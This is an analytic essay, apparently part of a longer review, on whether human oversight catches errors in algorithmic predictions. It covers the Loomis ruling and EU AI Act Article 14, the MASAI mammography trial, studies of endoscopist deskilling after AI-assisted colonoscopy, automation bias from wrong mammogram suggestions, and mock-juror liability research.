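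The burden of overriding a default doesn't fully explain people's decisions, though. Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation, but they rejected a third of them and were more likely to do so when the warning was false. A default raises the amount of contrary evidence a person needs, but strong evidence can still outweigh it. Green and Chen also tried entering the algorithm's estimate on the form in advance, so participants who disagreed had to change it. This made no clear difference to accuracy compared with displaying the estimate. The participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so the result fits the idea that fear of blame matters more than the effort of changing an answer.

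### Legal duties of human oversight

Legislators and courts often justify risk scores by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, must come with a notice of its limitations when used at sentencing. The court also told judges and staff to use discretion with each defendant. Green and Chen object that this requires people to recognise bad predictions, which their participants could not reliably do.

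Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Some tools for predicting reoffending fall into this category. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

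Knowing about automation bias doesn't give a person the information needed to spot a mistake. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 oversight policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks such rules can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works.

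De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings are the best field evidence for human oversight, because the workers' freedom to disagree limited the harm from wrong scores. But the findings support a narrower rule than "keep a human in the loop", because those workers had their own sources of information, experience of deciding without the score and permission to reject it. An official who sees only the score and the facts used to calculate it is in much the same position as Green and Chen's participants.

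Selective advice, as tested by Noti and Chen, would shift part of the monitoring to a second algorithm, which would itself need monitoring. Oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy, as when Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants whom the score rated as risky. A test of whether judges catch prediction errors would count some of that leniency as failure.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomized trial with wrong scores about real children would be unethical. But an agency could still meet Green's demand for evidence by putting altered scores on closed cases and checking whether its staff disagree with them, before it relies on those staff to catch the next fault.

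## Machine predictions in medical practice

Hospitals can check some machine predictions more thoroughly than courts can, because a cancer that doctors miss usually causes symptoms later. Cancer screening therefore provides some of the best evidence on how predictions affect routine work. It also shows how they affect people's own skills, which seem to have protected families in Allegheny County from wrong scores.

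### Breast screening with a fixed division of work

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. As Lund University explains, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. It also marked suspicious areas on the image.

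*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes early results that showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. But a single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

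Kohli describes this as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 73.8% with double reading. Together with the other figures, this implies that radiologists found about 262 cancers at screening without AI and 338 with it, for a sensitivity of about 80% with AI. Most of that improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years, and some might never have. Longer follow-up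 is needed to show how much the women gained from earlier treatment.

The hospitals fixed the division of work in advance, so no radiologist had to decide case by case whether an image needed a second reader. Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar way of assigning cases after their experiment with radiologists. Reliance still mattered, because a radiologist reading alone might look less carefully at an image with a low score. If that happened, it didn't noticeably raise the number of interval cancers. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain.

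### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies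 at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The table shows detection rates without AI. The second column for the individual centres is calculated from the reported totals.

| Centre | Before AI's introduction | AI-free days afterwards |
|---|---|---|
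| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All (1,443 colonoscopies) | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors seem mainly to have missed growths that were less dangerous.

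Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the detection rate fell because doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. But the study had no control group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate.

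One large change came in January 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload may have left the doctors tired or short of time. But the count excludes screening colonoscopies done before the suspension, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as plausible an explanation, especially since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases.

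On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still less than the 28.4% before they had any AI. This drop could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that doctors had become less attentive on all days and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask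 for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

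| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high as before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69.

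Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone. Their measure also ignores small growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians even while they used it, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

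Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese hospital, also found no decline in unaided detection. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, which makes this study closer to the Polish one. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the hospital introduced AI even seemed to improve in the rooms without it.

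Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, among 2,356 patients in each group, which might mean that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. High-grade adenomas also appeared to differ, at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts were similar, at 79 and 72. The percentages may be shares of all growths found, in which case the AI group's would be lower simply because AI finds more small growths.

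Beginners may be affected differently because they have no established skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six newly trained endoscopists in Poland and reported, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The result could reflect differences between the trainees, because there were so few of them and the study was not randomized.

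The largest recent study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), compared 42 randomly chosen hospitals and clinics for US veterans that received AI with 97 that had yet to receive it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. The first group's gain was measured while doctors had AI available, so the study can't show whether their skills without it declined. An editorial published with the study warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until the AI was removed, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

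### Why unaided skill matters for stability

A joint decision can be better than the machine's only if the person catches some of the machine's mistakes. If people lose the skill to catch them as they come to rely on the machine, the joint result depends more and more on the machine alone. An invented example shows why a hospital might not notice this loss. Suppose there are 100 growths to find, the doctor accepts everything the AI marks, and she is as likely to see a growth the AI misses as any other growth.

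| AI marks | Doctor would find alone | Found together | AI's misses found by doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 94 | 14 |
| 85 | 50 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 30 | 93 | 3 |

The joint result stays at about 93 because the AI improves while the doctor loses more than half her skill. A hospital that measured only the joint result would notice no change. If a new type of camera then reduced the AI's own detection to 60, the joint result would be 88 with the doctor's original skill, but only 72 with her skill in the last row.

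The last column matters for retraining because a growth that neither the doctor nor the AI finds doesn't enter the records. Developers can therefore learn about the AI's misses only from those the doctor catches, and as her skill declines, the records contain fewer examples that could correct the AI. Similarly, in the severity-grading example, the machine stopped improving when doctors' reliance rose quickly enough. Here developers can lose this information even if doctors never decide to rely on the AI more, because doctors become worse at the part of the task that the AI doesn't do for them.

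Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI turned off. Separate measurement would reveal a decline like the one in the table, but regular practice may not be enough to prevent one. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If the fall in their detection rate was a real loss of skill, working without AI nearly half the time didn't prevent it.

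### Wrong advice on mammograms

Doctors who still have their skills may fail to use them when an AI gives a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

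When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones about 25% and very experienced ones about 45%.

These figures don't measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced the radiologists' accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI. The right suggestions may have raised their accuracy above its usual level. A wrong rating may also be only one step from the right one, and an error that small doesn't necessarily change what happens to the patient.

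AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that many readers stopped looking before they had seen enough to disagree with the AI, rather than weighing its answer against what they saw. If so, telling readers to think critically about the AI's answer would help little unless they also searched the whole image.

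Developers can reduce such misses by lowering the AI's threshold for marking an image as suspicious, but this creates more false alarms. Half the endoscopists who answered a survey in the US veterans study said their AI already produced too many.

The mammogram experiments are consistent with the MASAI trial, in which the AI made mistakes only at its usual rate. But if a model became less accurate, for example after a hospital bought new X-ray machines, readers who are easily misled by it would miss more cancers.

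### How liability encourages agreement

Doctors may also follow advice they doubt because they would have to defend a decision to reject it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and in another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided against the radiologist 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

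A malpractice case over a missed disease begins with a patient who had the disease, so if the AI warned the radiologist, the warning was right. Jurors could reasonably think that the warning gave the radiologist more reason to look again, but they don't see the patients for whom the radiologist correctly rejected a false alarm, just as judges don't learn which of the people they jail were harmless.

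The effect on a doctor's decision resembles that of the bail recommendations in Kentucky. Suppose she orders a follow-up scan if

chance of disease × cost to her of missing it > cost to her of an unnecessary scan

Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 unit to an unnecessary scan. Missing the disease is a loss of 75 units if the AI flagged it, because she would probably lose in court, and 40 if the AI missed it too. She then orders a scan for any patient whose risk is above 1.3% if the AI gives a warning, but only above 2.5% if it finds nothing. A patient with a 1.5% risk and an AI warning gets a scan, while a patient with a 2.2% risk and no warning does not. Those risks already take the AI's answer into account, so liability makes the doctor count it a second time.

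The legal pressure on a radiologist to agree with an AI can be the same whether or not the AI is accurate. In simulated cases, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which suggests that disclosing it would weaken this pressure. The American Medical Association wants laws that would require companies to disclose performance data and would protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

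Double-checking AI results could also reduce doctors' risk in court, according to research by Bernstein's team. Bettelheim, who reports the finding, questions whether doctors can find the time. A hospital that introduces AI to save reading time, as the Swedish trial did, would lose some of that saving if its doctors read scans twice to protect themselves.

All of this evidence concerns how jurors judge doctors, and mock jurors don't face a real patient or hear a full trial. Courts have set few precedents, and Bernstein presents the rise in unnecessary scans as a concern about the future. Whether doctors change their decisions probably depends on what they believe about juries, which these studies didn't measure.

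If doctors respond this way, the records used for retraining will capture the AI's false alarms more reliably than its misses. Follow-up scans will show developers which warnings were false, so they can correct those mistakes. Patients whom the AI cleared will get fewer scans, and its misses will enter the records only if the disease later becomes obvious and someone connects it to the earlier image.
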